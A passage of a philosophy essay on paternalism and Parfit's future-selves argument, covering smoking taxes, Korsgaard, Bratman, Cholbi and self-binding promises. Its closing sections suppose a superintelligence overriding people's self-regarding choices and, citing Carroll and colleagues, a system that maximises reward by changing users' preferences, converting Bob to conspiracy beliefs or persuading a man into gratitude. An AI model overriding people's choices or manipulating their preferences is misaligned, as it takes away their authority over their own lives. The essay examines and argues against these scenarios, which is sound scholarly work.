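The estimate also depends on whose preferences count. Rasmusen (2012) explains that the model represents a person as a series of selves and judges a tax by how well it serves the first. Economists can use these selves as an accounting device without accepting Parfit's view of identity. But choosing the first self is taking sides, as Schelling put it. It also means that the tax protects a young smoker's plan to quit from his later impulses, but not the old man from the young one's indifference. If Parfit's boy always cares so little about his old age that he plans to smoke all his life, his preferences never conflict, and this argument gives no reason to tax him.

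A blog post, *Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you*, avoids this by dropping the assumption of inconsistency. A paternalist needs only to discount another person's future welfare less steeply than that person does. This would justify taxing the consistent smoker and making young people save for retirement. But it replaces the smoker's own view of how much his old age matters with the official's, as any hard paternalist would. The post defends this by asking why a young woman should be free to hurt a sixty-year-old who merely shares her body, which brings back the idea that the future self is a separate victim.

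In a reply to Gruber published by the Cato Institute, a writer who had also decided not to smoke objected that not even a better-informed future self should overrule a person's fundamental choices. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a tax, since people can pay the tax and keep smoking, and even Feinberg accepted taxes meant to discourage smoking. But every smoker pays the same tax, whether or not it helps them. A teenager who keeps meaning to quit may be glad of the extra dollar on a pack, but a seventy-year-old man who has smoked for fifty years also pays it and has much less to gain from quitting.

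## Does being one agent over time give a person authority over her later selves?

One objection to taxes, bans and compulsory pensions is that a person's old age is her own to risk. Feinberg raised this objection, but he assumed that a whole life belongs to the person living it, and Parfit thought the unity of a life too shallow to settle such questions. Other philosophers have tried to explain where a person's authority over her later years comes from. They argue that she makes her life into one life by acting and planning, and that she could do neither if those years lay outside her control. They want to protect *diachronic autonomy*, which means governing one's own life over time by making plans and commitments and carrying them out.

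### Having one life to lead

The American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She supposed for the sake of argument that Parfit was right that nothing deep makes her the same subject of experience as whoever will occupy her body in the future. She argued that she would still have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent.

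Korsgaard starts by asking what makes someone one person at a single moment. A man reading an article may also be tapping his foot and feeling thirsty, and he may have ambitions and vices that never cross his mind as he reads. If no soul owns all this, it is unclear what makes him one person. Korsgaard answers that he has to act, and he has only one body to act with. She discusses patients whose surgeons have cut the nerves between the two halves of the brain, so that in some experiments each half works on its own. One such man held his wife off with one hand and tried to hug her with the other. When the two halves send the limbs contradictory signals, he gets nothing done until the conflict is resolved, and the same is true of conflicting motives in an ordinary brain.

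People also deliberate from a single point of view. A man who wants both a cigarette and healthy lungs looks for reasons to choose one, as if he were something over and above both desires, rather than waiting to see which desire is stronger. Korsgaard allows that the stronger desire may in fact be what moves him, but he can't think of it that way while he is making up his mind.

A series of agents might occupy one body in turn, so Korsgaard looks to what people choose, rather than to their bodies, to explain what makes someone one agent over time. Careers, friendships and families take years, and even a daily run makes sense only for someone who expects to go on living in the body she is exercising. Korsgaard concludes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

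At one point she describes this unity as cooperation, in which the present and later occupants of a body need one another if any of them is to have much of a life. But she finds the description misleading, because it assumes a present self with its own reasons, apart from those of later selves. Choosing any action, however trivial, takes a person some way into the future, so she thinks nobody can say clearly what a merely present self would be.

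This changes Parfit's question about the smoker. He imagined a young man who has present concerns and must decide how much to care about an old man. If Korsgaard is right, the young man can't fully describe his present concerns without referring to the years ahead. That is convincing for a medical student, whose studies are aimed at a later career, but less so for someone who wants a cigarette, because smoking one takes only about five minutes.

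Parfit could reply that unity of this kind is still shallow, since a group of people can have it too. Korsgaard accepts that groups can be agents, but she would compare a person to a state, not to a nation as Parfit does. She uses "nation" to mean a people with a shared history. A state exists only when its citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning together. Neither has a soul, yet for practical reasons we have to treat a state's identity as more definite. A people can fade gradually into its neighbours, but we need to know, for example, which government owes a debt.

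Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that we can see ourselves in two ways, as objects whose behaviour has causes and as agents who must decide what to do. In *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity*, a page of lecture notes, Green (1999) asks why the agent's view should take priority when the two conflict. We can't avoid acting, but we can't avoid trying to explain the world either. The agent's view also seems to depend on facts about the world, since I can't be the same agent in three months if by then I have no view of anything. Green also wonders whether Korsgaard's argument helps with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone learns that his body will be tortured after a surgeon has changed his memories and character, since whether he will feel the pain doesn't look like a question about what he has to do.

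This last doubt matters for the smoker because Parfit was mainly concerned with the old man's suffering. Korsgaard says in a note that physical pains seem to have less to do with *which* person one is than almost any other mental event does, and she connects them with the animal each of us also is. So her argument bears more on who should make the decision than on who gets hurt. Even on that first question, it covers only how the smoker should think of himself when he chooses. An official deciding whether to stop him is not choosing from the smoker's point of view, and needs a further reason to respect it.

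### Plans and stories

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), the American philosopher Michael Bratman explains how plans connect the parts of a person's life. He begins from three features of adult human beings. They reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as agents who persist through time and who begin, develop and complete long projects. A woman who has decided to become a surgeon doesn't need to reconsider her career every morning. Her decision settles where she will apply and rules out jobs that would leave no time for study. In Bratman's view, rational planners keep their plans consistent, find the means to carry them out, and don't drop them without reason.

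Bratman explains these requirements partly by the value of governing oneself. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts this explanation for a single moment, since someone who wants an end but ignores the means is failing to govern herself, but doubts that it extends over longer periods. A woman who aims at medicine at twenty and at law at thirty may govern herself well at both ages, and it isn't obvious that she has failed at anything in between. If that is right, self-governance over time is a good that many people want rather than something every agent must have.

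In *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), Bratman's critic Edward Hinchman doubts that there is, as Bratman claims, a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time. Hinchman separates two things we think an action requires. Whoever performs it must remain the same person until it is finished, and it must be a single performance, one exercise of self-government from beginning to end. Training as a surgeon could meet both requirements. A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day from eighteen to sixty-eight is one person throughout, but nothing need unite his 365,000 or so cigarettes into one performance. Hinchman also mentions an unwilling addict who plans. Such a man may organise his whole day around the next cigarette, with very stable intentions, and still not be governing himself.

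The American philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that a person makes herself one person over time by understanding her life as a continuing story. She has also argued that unifying a life takes two attitudes at once. A person must treat her past and future selves as others, but she would have no motive to unify her life unless she also identified with them. A smoker who gives his cigarettes to a neighbour on Sunday night is treating Monday's self as an opponent, but he bothers only because he expects to be the one who falls ill. People can therefore divide themselves into selves as part of running their own lives, and their doing so isn't a reason for outsiders to take one self's side.

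### Costs that belong to the whole person

Korsgaard's account of which links between earlier and later selves matter also bears on the harm principle. Parfit counted a lasting belief as a link, whatever made it last. Korsgaard gives more weight to beliefs and desires that last because the person examined, decided on or endorsed them than to unquestioned ones left over from childhood, and she calls the favoured links *authorial*. On this view, someone can change drastically and still be herself in the way that matters, provided she brought about the change. A coward who sincerely wants to be brave could take a drug for it and still be himself in this sense. If somebody else altered his character without asking, that would break the kind of continuity he cares about, even if he ended up equally brave.

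With authorial links added, the case for authority over later selves runs as follows:

1. People can act and plan only if they treat themselves as single agents over time.
2. Most plans worth having take years, so a person must make decisions whose costs will fall on her later selves.
3. Those later selves are not bystanders. They inherit her projects and help to author them, by carrying them on, revising them or giving them up.
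4. The costs of a project belong to its authors.
5. So the costs that a later self bears are the person's own, and in accepting them she harms nobody else.

If this argument works, the harm principle protects a woman's choices about her own life however much she later changes. The argument also avoids the objection that the unity of a life is a trivial fact, since on this account the unity consists in something she does.

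The fourth step is open to question. A son who takes over his father's farm helps to author its future, but his father may still have wronged him by mortgaging it to pay for gambling. Parfit wrote in 1973 that if we can inherit our parents' commitments, later selves can inherit commitments too, but he also noted that most of us don't think our own commitments bind our children. A defender of the argument can reply that the son had a life before the farm and could have refused it, while no later self has a life apart from the one she inherits. A woman of sixty can't treat her bad back as a stranger's doing while claiming the skill, the house and the marriage as her own. This gives her a good reason to take responsibility for her past, but it doesn't yet establish what her neighbours may do about her future.

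### Taking over someone else's choices

In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) explains why outsiders should respect the agent's point of view. In his account, a paternalist thinks her judgement is better than another person's and substitutes it for his. She wrongs him because she briefly tries to *be* him, exercising his powers of choice for him.

Cholbi names three such powers. *Recognition* is seeing something as worth choosing, *discrimination* is choosing among the things one recognises, and *satisfaction* is carrying the choice out. The recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult child from drinking could interfere with any of them. If she censors his world until alcohol never seems worth choosing, she interferes with recognition. If she lies about how dangerous it is, she interferes with discrimination. If he has already decided not to drink and she hides a hard-drinking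 friend's invitation to go out, she interferes only with satisfaction. Cholbi made all three methods deceptive so that any difference between them comes from the paternalism and not from the lying.

He ranks interference with recognition as the worst, other things being equal, and interference with satisfaction as the mildest. Whoever controls what someone sees as worth choosing also controls what he will weigh up and pursue, and these do most to make him a distinct person. The ranking also reflects how much mistrust each kind of interference shows. A mother who hides the phone call trusts her son's aims and doubts only his willpower, but one who censors what he is exposed to thinks it unsafe for him even to consider a drink.

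Korsgaard's authorial links give another objection to the censorship. If it works, the child will reach seventy sober without ever having decided to be, and a change his mother made from outside will separate him from the young man he was. Although she acts for the sake of his later self, she makes that self less his own work. This objection doesn't apply to a mother who simply keeps no wine in the house.

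According to Cholbi, bribes can be paternalistic too. If I pay you to do something for your own good because I think your judgement is poor, I give you a reason unrelated to why it is worth doing. By the same reasoning, a cigarette tax meant to protect smokers is mildly paternalistic, since it deters them through price without making them think about their health.

A paternalist may have excellent evidence that someone chooses badly. Cholbi replies that we owe people respect whether or not they judge well. Respecting them means honouring the boundaries between agents and supposing that their aims rest on adequate reasons, even when those reasons wouldn't persuade us. This is a plausible account of how separate people should treat each other. But it depends on knowing where one agent ends and another begins, and Parfit's argument places something like that boundary within a single life.

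### Which self is the owner?

In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Kyle van Oosterum uses the mother's case to challenge Cholbi's ranking. Van Oosterum argues that she may censor what her child is exposed to for the sake of the old man he will become. If so, interfering with recognition, the power Cholbi most wanted to protect, is not always so wrong.

Someone on Cholbi's side might reply that the child owns all his successive selves, so he is entitled to shape the person he will be at seventy as well as the person he is at twenty. If his mother interferes for the old man's sake, she forces on him an aim he hasn't adopted, never making his later selves worse off, and so takes over his future identity along with his present one.

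Van Oosterum responds by asking which self is the owner. Even if there is a person over and above all the stages of a life, every choice is made by a self at a particular time, such as the twenty-year-old. He sees no reason why the twenty-year-old should settle what the man of seventy can become, and he calls this "chronologically unfair", a phrase he borrows from Rawls.

Making a decision at a particular time doesn't make someone only a temporary owner of their life. A minister who signs a treaty one afternoon can bind the state for decades, because she holds an office in the state without owning it. On Korsgaard's view, a man of twenty similarly acts for the whole person because he is the one who has to act at that time, and at forty he will act for the same person with the same authority. A paternalist could reply that many constitutions limit what one government may give away, while a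 young man has no constitution. But states normally adopt those limits themselves, and neighbouring states can't impose them whenever they judge a treaty unfair to later citizens.

The charge of unfairness has a weakness, because earlier selves can make it too. Rawls was discussing generations, and his concern was that later people enjoy what earlier people worked for without bearing the same burden, which gives the earlier people the complaint. Among selves, the complaint would belong to a student who works through her twenties for the comfort of her fifty-year-old self. If fairness between selves matters, it limits what outsiders may demand of the young as well as what the young may do to their older selves.

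Van Oosterum says in a note that his case for interference covers any serious loss of welfare, not only damage to the later self's powers of choice. Otherwise it would apply mainly to extreme cases such as addiction. But the complaint about fairness concerned the old man's chance to shape his own identity. A smoker who falls ill at sixty-eight has lost his health, but he has had fifty years to shape his life through his own choices, including the choice to quit, though addiction made that one harder. To count the loss of health as grounds for force, van Oosterum has to return to the claim that the old man is relevantly like someone else.

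He thinks future selves pose less of a threat to theories of paternalism that don't mention practical identity. The philosopher Jonathan Parry has recently proposed one. According to *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary by the London School of Economics, where Parry teaches, competent people have a right to control how others may use their *good*, much like their rights over their bodies and property. Someone who benefits me without adequately consulting my will is trespassing, rather as if she had taken my car without asking in order to wash it.

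In another paper, Van Oosterum places Parry's earlier work among theories on which a person's will excludes certain reasons. On some of these theories, if you have refused something, the good it would do you shouldn't be my motive for acting. On Parry's version, that good doesn't help to justify what I do, whatever my motive.

A right to control one's good still has to belong to someone. If it belongs to the person as a whole, the smoker can exercise it at eighteen, and an official may not use the harm to his lungs in old age to justify stopping him. If the old man instead has a separate right over his own good, the official lacks his permission as well as the smoker's, and can't ask for it for another fifty years. The official could compare this to rescuing an unconscious stranger without asking, but we do that only when nobody with the authority to refuse for the stranger has refused. Whether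 an eighteen-year-old has that authority over the man of sixty-eight is the original question. So theories like Parry's still face the problem of later selves, and they need something like Korsgaard's argument to determine whose will counts.

### The surgeon and the smoker

Suppose Ruth starts training as a surgeon at 26. For eight years she works nights and sees little of her friends. At 45 she has a bad back, sleeps poorly and is less patient than she used to be. She still wants to be a surgeon and would do it all again. The smoker, by contrast, took his first cigarette because somebody offered him one. He never decided to be a smoker, and at 68 he has to rest halfway up the stairs.

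We would stop a hospital from forcing a stranger to work as Ruth did, but the argument from shared projects easily explains why she doesn't need protection from her younger self. She might seem to need it if we looked only at how much she had changed and how much the work had harmed her. But her exhaustion comes from a project she has carried on for two decades, and she brought about many of the changes herself. The smoker's breathlessness doesn't come from any project that the old man is still pursuing. His craving links him to the boy of eighteen, but only in the way an unexamined childhood belief would.

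So far the argument protects Ruth from paternalism but not the smoker, yet each of their stories could have gone differently. Ruth might have left medicine at 35, bitterly regretting it, with the same bad back. Another smoker might have thought hard about the risk, decided that a life with cigarettes suited him better, and still thought so at 68.

| Person | Plan at the start | Plan held later | Do the later costs serve a shared project? |
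|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who stays in medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth, who leaves at 35 | Yes | No | No |
| Careless smoker | No | No | No |
| Deliberate smoker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone would say that Ruth should have been free to train only if she was going to stay. On her first day nobody, including Ruth, could have known whether she would. Her freedom to start can't depend on whether the costs turn out to serve a lasting project. She had the standing to make plans for her own life, including plans that would fail, and the careless smoker has the same standing.

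But this defence differs from the one in the numbered argument. It assigns the costs to the later self because the person who chose them had the authority to do so, rather than because the later self shares the project, and that authority is harder to prove. Korsgaard argues that people need it to lead lives at all. If so, it should matter most in the choices that shape their lives. A rule that stopped Ruth from working as a surgeon to protect her back would close off the life she wanted, whereas a ban on selling cigarettes would leave the careless smoker's career, friendships and family almost unchanged. Arneson drew a similar contrast between seat belts and a religious dictatorship, and a concern for agency gives a reason to accept it.

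Defenders of the smoker can reply, with Cholbi, that it is for him to say which of his choices matter, and that an official who sorts them into important and trivial has already begun to choose for him. This is a strong reply to a government with a list of approved pleasures, and it protects the smoker who has thought about how he wants to live and made smoking part of it. It does less for someone who would say he just never got round to stopping. A ban on sales also leaves people free to think smoking worthwhile and only prevents them from acting on that view. This is interference with satisfaction, which Cholbi ranks as the mildest kind, but he does so partly because the mother who hides the phone call shares her son's aim. A government that bans sales doesn't share the smoker's.

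The defence therefore covers both people, but unequally. Ruth can claim that stopping her would take away much of what authority over a life is for. The careless smoker can appeal to a general presumption against interference. That presumption is harder to override when the interference tries to change his aims than when it makes cigarettes harder to buy.

### Binding a later self

People also use authority over their later selves to limit what those selves can do. Parfit's young Russian socialist made his wife promise never to let him take back his gift of land to the peasants. Parfit contrasted him with a man who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend may ignore the begging, and Odysseus's crew may leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sing. Parfit thought neither case had to be explained by separate selves, because addiction and extraordinary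 temptation cloud judgement. The middle-aged Russian's judgement is clear, and normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. If his wife is still bound even after he tries to release her, it must be because the young man who received her promise has, in some sense, ceased to exist.

Parfit noticed an asymmetry in such promises. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. But if I say that I *and all my later selves* will help you, you could plausibly object that I can bind only my present self, since nobody can make a promise for somebody else.

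*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) turned this asymmetry against the example. The estates will come to the middle-aged man, so if an earlier self can't bind a later one, the young socialist has no right to sign away that man's inheritance, and his wife has no valid commitment to protect. She has also aged some twenty years, a period over which Parfit said he had lost strong connectedness to himself. She may therefore be a new self, bound by neither the old promise nor her marriage vows, and if she is no longer the Russian's wife, she can't revoke a document that requires his wife's consent. Even if she hasn't changed, marriage vows end with the death of a spouse, so if her husband's change of ideals counts as a death, she is his widow and no longer his wife.

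The comedy depends on treating each change of self as complete. Beck also considered the milder view that weak links between selves leave weak obligations. On this view, the wife keeps part of her duty to the young man. But her husband still has many of the young man's memories and traits, so he keeps part of the power to release her. Beck thought it unclear whether the partial duty and the partial power cancel out.

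Ordinary promises raise a similar problem. In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, Palmer imagines a failing artist who is about to jump off a bridge. A wealthy investor offers to make his name, and asks only that the artist help him if he is ever in need. Years later the artist is famous, and the investor is living on the streets and asks for help. Both men have changed so much that, on Parfit's view, the artist could reasonably say that neither party to the bargain still exists. Palmer finds this conclusion repugnant, as most people would.

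Palmer also points out that we ask for promises because people change, so a promise that weakens as its maker changes fails in exactly the circumstances it was made for. While the artist is still the grateful man on the bridge, he is willing to help anyway, and the investor needs the promise only for the years after that. Palmer adds that he can't make practical sense of an obligation that fades, such as a duty to keep a secret to a certain degree. This second objection is weaker, because a duty might fade simply by becoming easier for competing reasons to outweigh.

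One reply open to Parfit is that he never claimed that reductionism *entails* that commitments lapse, and he allowed that later selves might inherit them. The artist would then inherit his earlier self's obligation along with the career. But if earlier selves can pass on obligations, they have authority to impose burdens on later ones. Anyone who accepts this for the artist's promise, or for the Russian's land, needs some other reason to deny it for the smoker's lungs. The promise benefited the artist's later self far more than cigarettes benefit the smoker's, but this is a judgement about how good the exchange was, which Mill wanted to leave to the person making it.

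Agreements to be restrained raise the same problem in medicine. A patient with a recurring mental illness may sign a *Ulysses contract*, which allows doctors to treat her by force in a later episode even if she then refuses. Cholbi holds that such treatment is not paternalistic, because the patient's own judgement supports it. This argument works only if the woman who signed and the woman who resists are the same agent, since a signature from someone else, such as her sister, would not have the same effect.

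Suppose she signs at thirty and has episodes at thirty-two and at sixty. On the invented scale used earlier, where a person's full claim to decide was 150, a connectedness of 0.95 at thirty-two gives her agreement a weight of about 143. If connectedness has fallen to 0.3 by sixty, the weight is 45. Wilkinson's rule uses the same reduction to limit what a young smoker may do to his older self. If we accept that limit, we must also accept that her instructions for her own protection have lost more than two-thirds of their authority by the time she is sixty.

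A defender of the rule could say that earlier selves keep the power to protect later selves and lose only the power to harm them, just as parents may have a child vaccinated but may not send him down a mine. This would allow doctors to honour the patient's agreement, but for the wrong reason. She signed because she wanted the decision to be hers, whereas if doctors may use force because the treatment is good for her, they may equally use it on a patient who never signed anything. Nor would this defence justify commitments made for another person's sake, such as a woman's guarantee of her brother's loan.

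But the unity of agency doesn't give the earlier self final authority. If one person is the author of the whole life, the middle-aged Russian has the same authority as the young man, and may change his mind and release his wife from her promise. The only debts he can't cancel are those he owes to other people, like the artist's debt. Bratman also distinguishes binding oneself from governing oneself. He thinks that Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully over time, but that the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

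Restraint by agreement is therefore easiest to defend when craving or illness has temporarily taken away the judgement a person needs to revise the agreement. A friend who is keeping the smoker's cigarettes can ignore him when he telephones at midnight. If he comes round a month later, calm and rested, and says he has thought about it and wants them back, the friend should return them. Psychiatrists have a harder task. Their patient may be refusing treatment because she is ill, or because she has learnt since signing the agreement what the drugs do to her, and it is hard to tell which on the first night of an episode.

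## What could a superintelligence that accepted the argument override?

The friends, doctors and officials in the earlier cases can't do very much, because they seldom know what a person will be like in thirty years and can't watch what she does every day. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, might be able to do both. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence keeps strictly to Mill's harm principle but also accepts Parfit's view that harming a distant later self is morally like harming someone else. It could then stop much of what Mill wanted to protect without departing from his wording.

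Nobody seems to have published a version of this argument about a superintelligence, so the one below is a reconstruction from Parfit's premises and the rules and invented numbers in the earlier cases. Hendrycks (2026) comes closest in *Eigenism*, where he asks what an AI that saw its own identity as a matter of degree would have reason to care about. He answers that it would weight each individual's wellbeing by how much of the AI's own pattern of memories, relationships and projects that individual carries, then add up the results.

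An AI that weighs harm by its connectedness to the person harmed would be poorly suited to upholding Mill's principle. Suppose its connectedness to a man it has worked with for ten years is 0.2, and to a stranger 0.001. A harm of 10 then counts as 2 if it falls on the man and 0.01 if it falls on the stranger, so the AI has far more reason to stop its own user from smoking than to stop somebody from attacking the stranger. Hendrycks hopes that shared history will give AI systems a lasting reason to protect people, and he compares the bond to parents' devotion to an infant. The comparison is meant to explain why a stronger party might care for a weaker one, but parents are also the standard example of people who may overrule those they care for. The argument about Mill needs an impartial superintelligence, which gives a stranger's injury the same weight as anyone else's.

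### Sorting choices by how late the harm falls

How much an impartial system could stop depends on how fast connectedness fades. Suppose it falls by either 1 or 3 per cent a year.

| Years until the harm | Connectedness, falling 1% a year | Connectedness, falling 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Neither rate was measured. The one-year personality correlation of .96 would suggest a fall of about 4 per cent, but a correlation doesn't measure the share of memories and beliefs that survive, and people probably change more slowly as they get older.

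Four adults each understand the risk they are taking. A climber may fall on Saturday. A woman borrows to travel the world and will struggle to repay the money five years from now. A man joins a strict religious sect at 25, gives up his education and his old friends, and at 45 has no qualifications, no savings and nobody to turn to outside it. A smoker of 28 will have failing lungs at 68. The harm is set at 100 in every case to isolate the effect of delay.

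The superintelligence might use a cut-off and treat a later self as someone else once connectedness drops below 0.5. It might use a sliding scale, giving the person's claim to decide a weight of 150 times connectedness and overriding it when the harm exceeds that weight. Or it might adopt time-neutral paternalism and ignore the delay before the harm.

| Choice | Harm after | Cut-off | Sliding scale | Time-neutral |
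|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Days | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| Debt | 5 years | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| Sect | 20 years | Allow | Allow at 1%, stop at 3% | Stop |
| Smoking | 40 years | Allow at 1%, stop at 3% | Nearly even at 1%, stop at 3% | Stop |

With a cut-off, what the system could override depends almost entirely on how fast connectedness falls. At 1 per cent a year, connectedness takes 69 years to fall by half, so hardly any adult choice qualifies. At 3 per cent it takes 23 years, so the system could take away the 28-year-old smoker's cigarettes if he were going to fall ill at 51, but not if he were going to fall ill at 50. A superintelligence that switched from 1 to 3 per cent would go from leaving nearly all adults alone to interfering with the habits of the young.

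The burden would fall mainly on the young. At 3 per cent, the cut-off covers harms that reach an 18-year-old after the age of 41, a 45-year-old after 68, and a 65-year-old after 88. So the system would take away a student's cigarettes but not his grandfather's. It would have to let the student smoke again when he was about 46, because an illness at 68 would then be near enough to count as harm to himself. Laws usually protect children and then leave adults alone, whereas this rule would give people their full liberty only as they approached old age.

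The sliding scale smooths out the jump at 51, but its verdicts depend just as much on invented numbers. At 1 per cent a year, the smoker's claim weighs 0.67 × 150, or just over 100, against a harm of 100. A slightly worse illness would justify overriding him, while a slightly higher value for his liberty would strengthen the case against it.

The sect is the hardest of the four cases. Joining it is likely to matter more to the man than a holiday loan matters to the traveller, so his claim should start higher. If it starts at 400, like that of the woman who gave up her career for her brother, it still weighs 0.54 × 400 = 216 after twenty years, and the system must let him join. It is also uncertain how connected he will remain to his earlier self. Conversion might change him so much in one year that the man who suffers is already distant from the man who chose. Or two decades of the same prayers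 among the same people might preserve his beliefs better than an ordinary life would. He would then keep his full liberty because the sect had stopped him from changing, while a man who kept learning and changing outside it would have less.

Whether "most self-harm" counts as harm to others therefore depends on which rule is used and how quickly people change. Under time-neutral paternalism, nearly all of it does. Under the cut-off, little of it does if people change slowly. If they change quickly, the cut-off covers much of the harm that young adults do to themselves, because heavy smoking, poor diet and neglected savings do their worst damage decades later. It would still leave out falls, drownings and overdoses, because the person who dies is closely connected to the one who took the risk. Hendrycks thinks that heavy intoxication can disconnect a person from her sober, planning self, so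 that in choosing a drug she is choosing for a near-stranger. If so, harm to the intoxicated self, including some overdoses, might count as harm to someone else within an hour. But the person who overdoses usually remembers her friends and her plans, and it seems wrong to say that someone else has died.

Two further limits apply even if people change quickly. First, Wilkinson's final principle would let a superintelligence keep cigarettes from the smoker but not make him exercise, because we rarely force people to do things for strangers. The principle therefore wouldn't cover much of the damage to later selves, which comes from what people fail to do. Second, a superintelligence would have forty years to find another way to prevent a harm forty years away. If it could repair the smoker's lungs at 68, it would have little reason to interfere at 28. But no medicine would give the man in the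 sect back the years between 25 and 45. So a more capable system would have less justification for overriding choices that harm people's bodies, and its strongest remaining case would be for overriding choices about how to spend a life, which Mill most wanted to protect.

### Which objections survive better prediction?

Mill's strongest argument against paternalism was that outsiders will probably interfere wrongly. A system that could forecast well would weaken this argument, and it could also interfere with fewer people. Suppose stopping someone from smoking does him 30 units of good if he would have come to regret it, and 20 units of harm if he wouldn't. If 60 out of 100 smokers would regret it, banning cigarettes does a net 60 × 30 − 40 × 20 = 1,000 units of good. A system that could identify those 60 and stop only them would do 1,800 units of good and leave the other 40 alone, including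 the man who has smoked for fifty years and is content. It might also have the near-omniscience that Schantz thought anyone would need to compare the dying oboist's options.

However, a smoker whom the system stops can't check its forecast. He never falls ill, and nothing in his life shows whether he would have if he had kept smoking. The system could test its forecasts by leaving a random group of smokers alone, but this would show only that they are usually right. He would have to trust the forecast about his own case, whereas anyone can read a law that applies to everybody and argue about the evidence for it.

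Some of what the system needs to predict may not be settled in advance. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons, twice in each session, over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the two patients were hard to compare. Some seemed to have simplified their way of deciding, while others seemed to vary at random. Simple AI models trained on each person's answers made more errors with people whose answers and ways of deciding kept changing.

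The participants judged strangers' claims to a kidney over two weeks, so the study doesn't show how well anyone could forecast a smoker's regrets forty years later. But it suggests that some changes of mind come from tiredness or inattention and others from thinking again. A superintelligence that predicted both kinds perfectly would still have to decide which changes deserved respect.

Connectedness also depends partly on a value judgment. Perfect knowledge of the smoker's brain would reveal how many memories he will have at 68 and how much of his character will survive, but not how much each should count. If moral character matters most, his connectedness might be 0.8, and if memories matter most, it might be 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, this choice decides whether the system may interfere, and more data can't settle it.

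Better prediction also lets the system warn the smoker instead of forcing him to stop. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can help or fail people, counts paternalism as unjustified where the helper could give the person the information he needs to make an informed choice. A forecast of lung failure at 68 is such information. If the smoker understands the forecast and keeps smoking, a soft paternalist has little reason left to interfere. The superintelligence would then have to defend hard paternalism or rely entirely on the claim that the man of 68 is someone else.

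The objection from authority doesn't depend on error. In *Identity Threat*, Cholbi imagines Tina, who loves her younger sister Ursula but doesn't trust her to choose a university, because Ursula tends to pick whatever is least demanding. Tina wants to intervene so that Ursula ends up somewhere that suits her. If Tina's forecasts were perfect, which isn't part of Cholbi's example, Ursula would have better reason to ask for her advice. But Ursula could still complain if Tina secretly withdrew one of her applications, since choosing a university is part of running her own life. If Korsgaard is right that a person makes her life one life by acting and planning, forecasting that life accurately doesn't give the forecaster the authority to run it.

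This is worse at scale, because nobody could easily escape a superintelligence that managed everyone's choices, whereas Ursula can argue with Tina, move out, or stop telling her things. The Slow Panic's newsletter essay *The Solved World* compares people under such a system to a slave whose generous master never punishes her, but who still isn't free because everything she enjoys depends on his goodwill. The comparison is too strong for a system that only removes cigarettes, but it fits one that sets its own figure for how fast people change, since that figure determines how much liberty they keep.

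The objection from learning has little force for one smoker, whose lesson comes too late to help him, but people learn how to choose by making many kinds of choices. Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, warns that someone who constantly uses an AI to find music, a career or a political candidate may forget how to do it herself. If a superintelligence blocked every choice with bad consequences after twenty years, people might stop thinking twenty years ahead. They would then need the protection more, and the system could cite their carelessness as a reason to extend it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, discuss the opposite policy, in which an AI system makes itself a little harder to rely on so that its users keep their skills.

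Even advice can leave a person with less to decide. Stanford University lecture notes on AI alignment include a thought experiment in which someone publishes a proof of whether God exists, so compelling that nobody can ever make up their own mind about it again. A perfect forecast of how a person's marriage will turn out might have a similar effect. People could still decline to hear the forecast, an option they wouldn't have with an intervention.

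### When the system shapes the later self

A long-lived superintelligence that talks to people every day will change them, so it would help to produce the later selves whose interests it cites. Doctors face this problem too, but only slightly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy someone's preferences, and they usually treat that function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the preferences change, partly because of what the system does, and ask whose preferences should score the result.

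In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up these scores, each based on Bob's preferences at the time, the total is zero after two rounds and positive after three, so its best policy is to convert him.

The same arithmetic applies to a superintelligence that takes away a man's cigarettes. He hates it at first, which scores −100. If the system can then persuade him to be grateful, he will score every later day highly. Human paternalists have to wait and see whether anyone thanks them, but a sufficiently persuasive system could make him grateful. His later gratitude would therefore be even weaker evidence than Captain Ahab's, because Ahab's sailors didn't choose his opinions for him.

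Using the person's original preferences instead doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt Parfit's example of a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would urge him on until he became a poet who hated being one, and would then keep him writing.

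"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and finds that all of them either reward the system for influence that people wouldn't want or make it too cautious to be useful. One of the eight uses the preferences that the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This would be attractive in the smoker's case, because it relies on what he would have thought at 68 without interference. But if a superintelligence had been advising everyone since childhood, it would be hard to know what anyone's values would have been without it.

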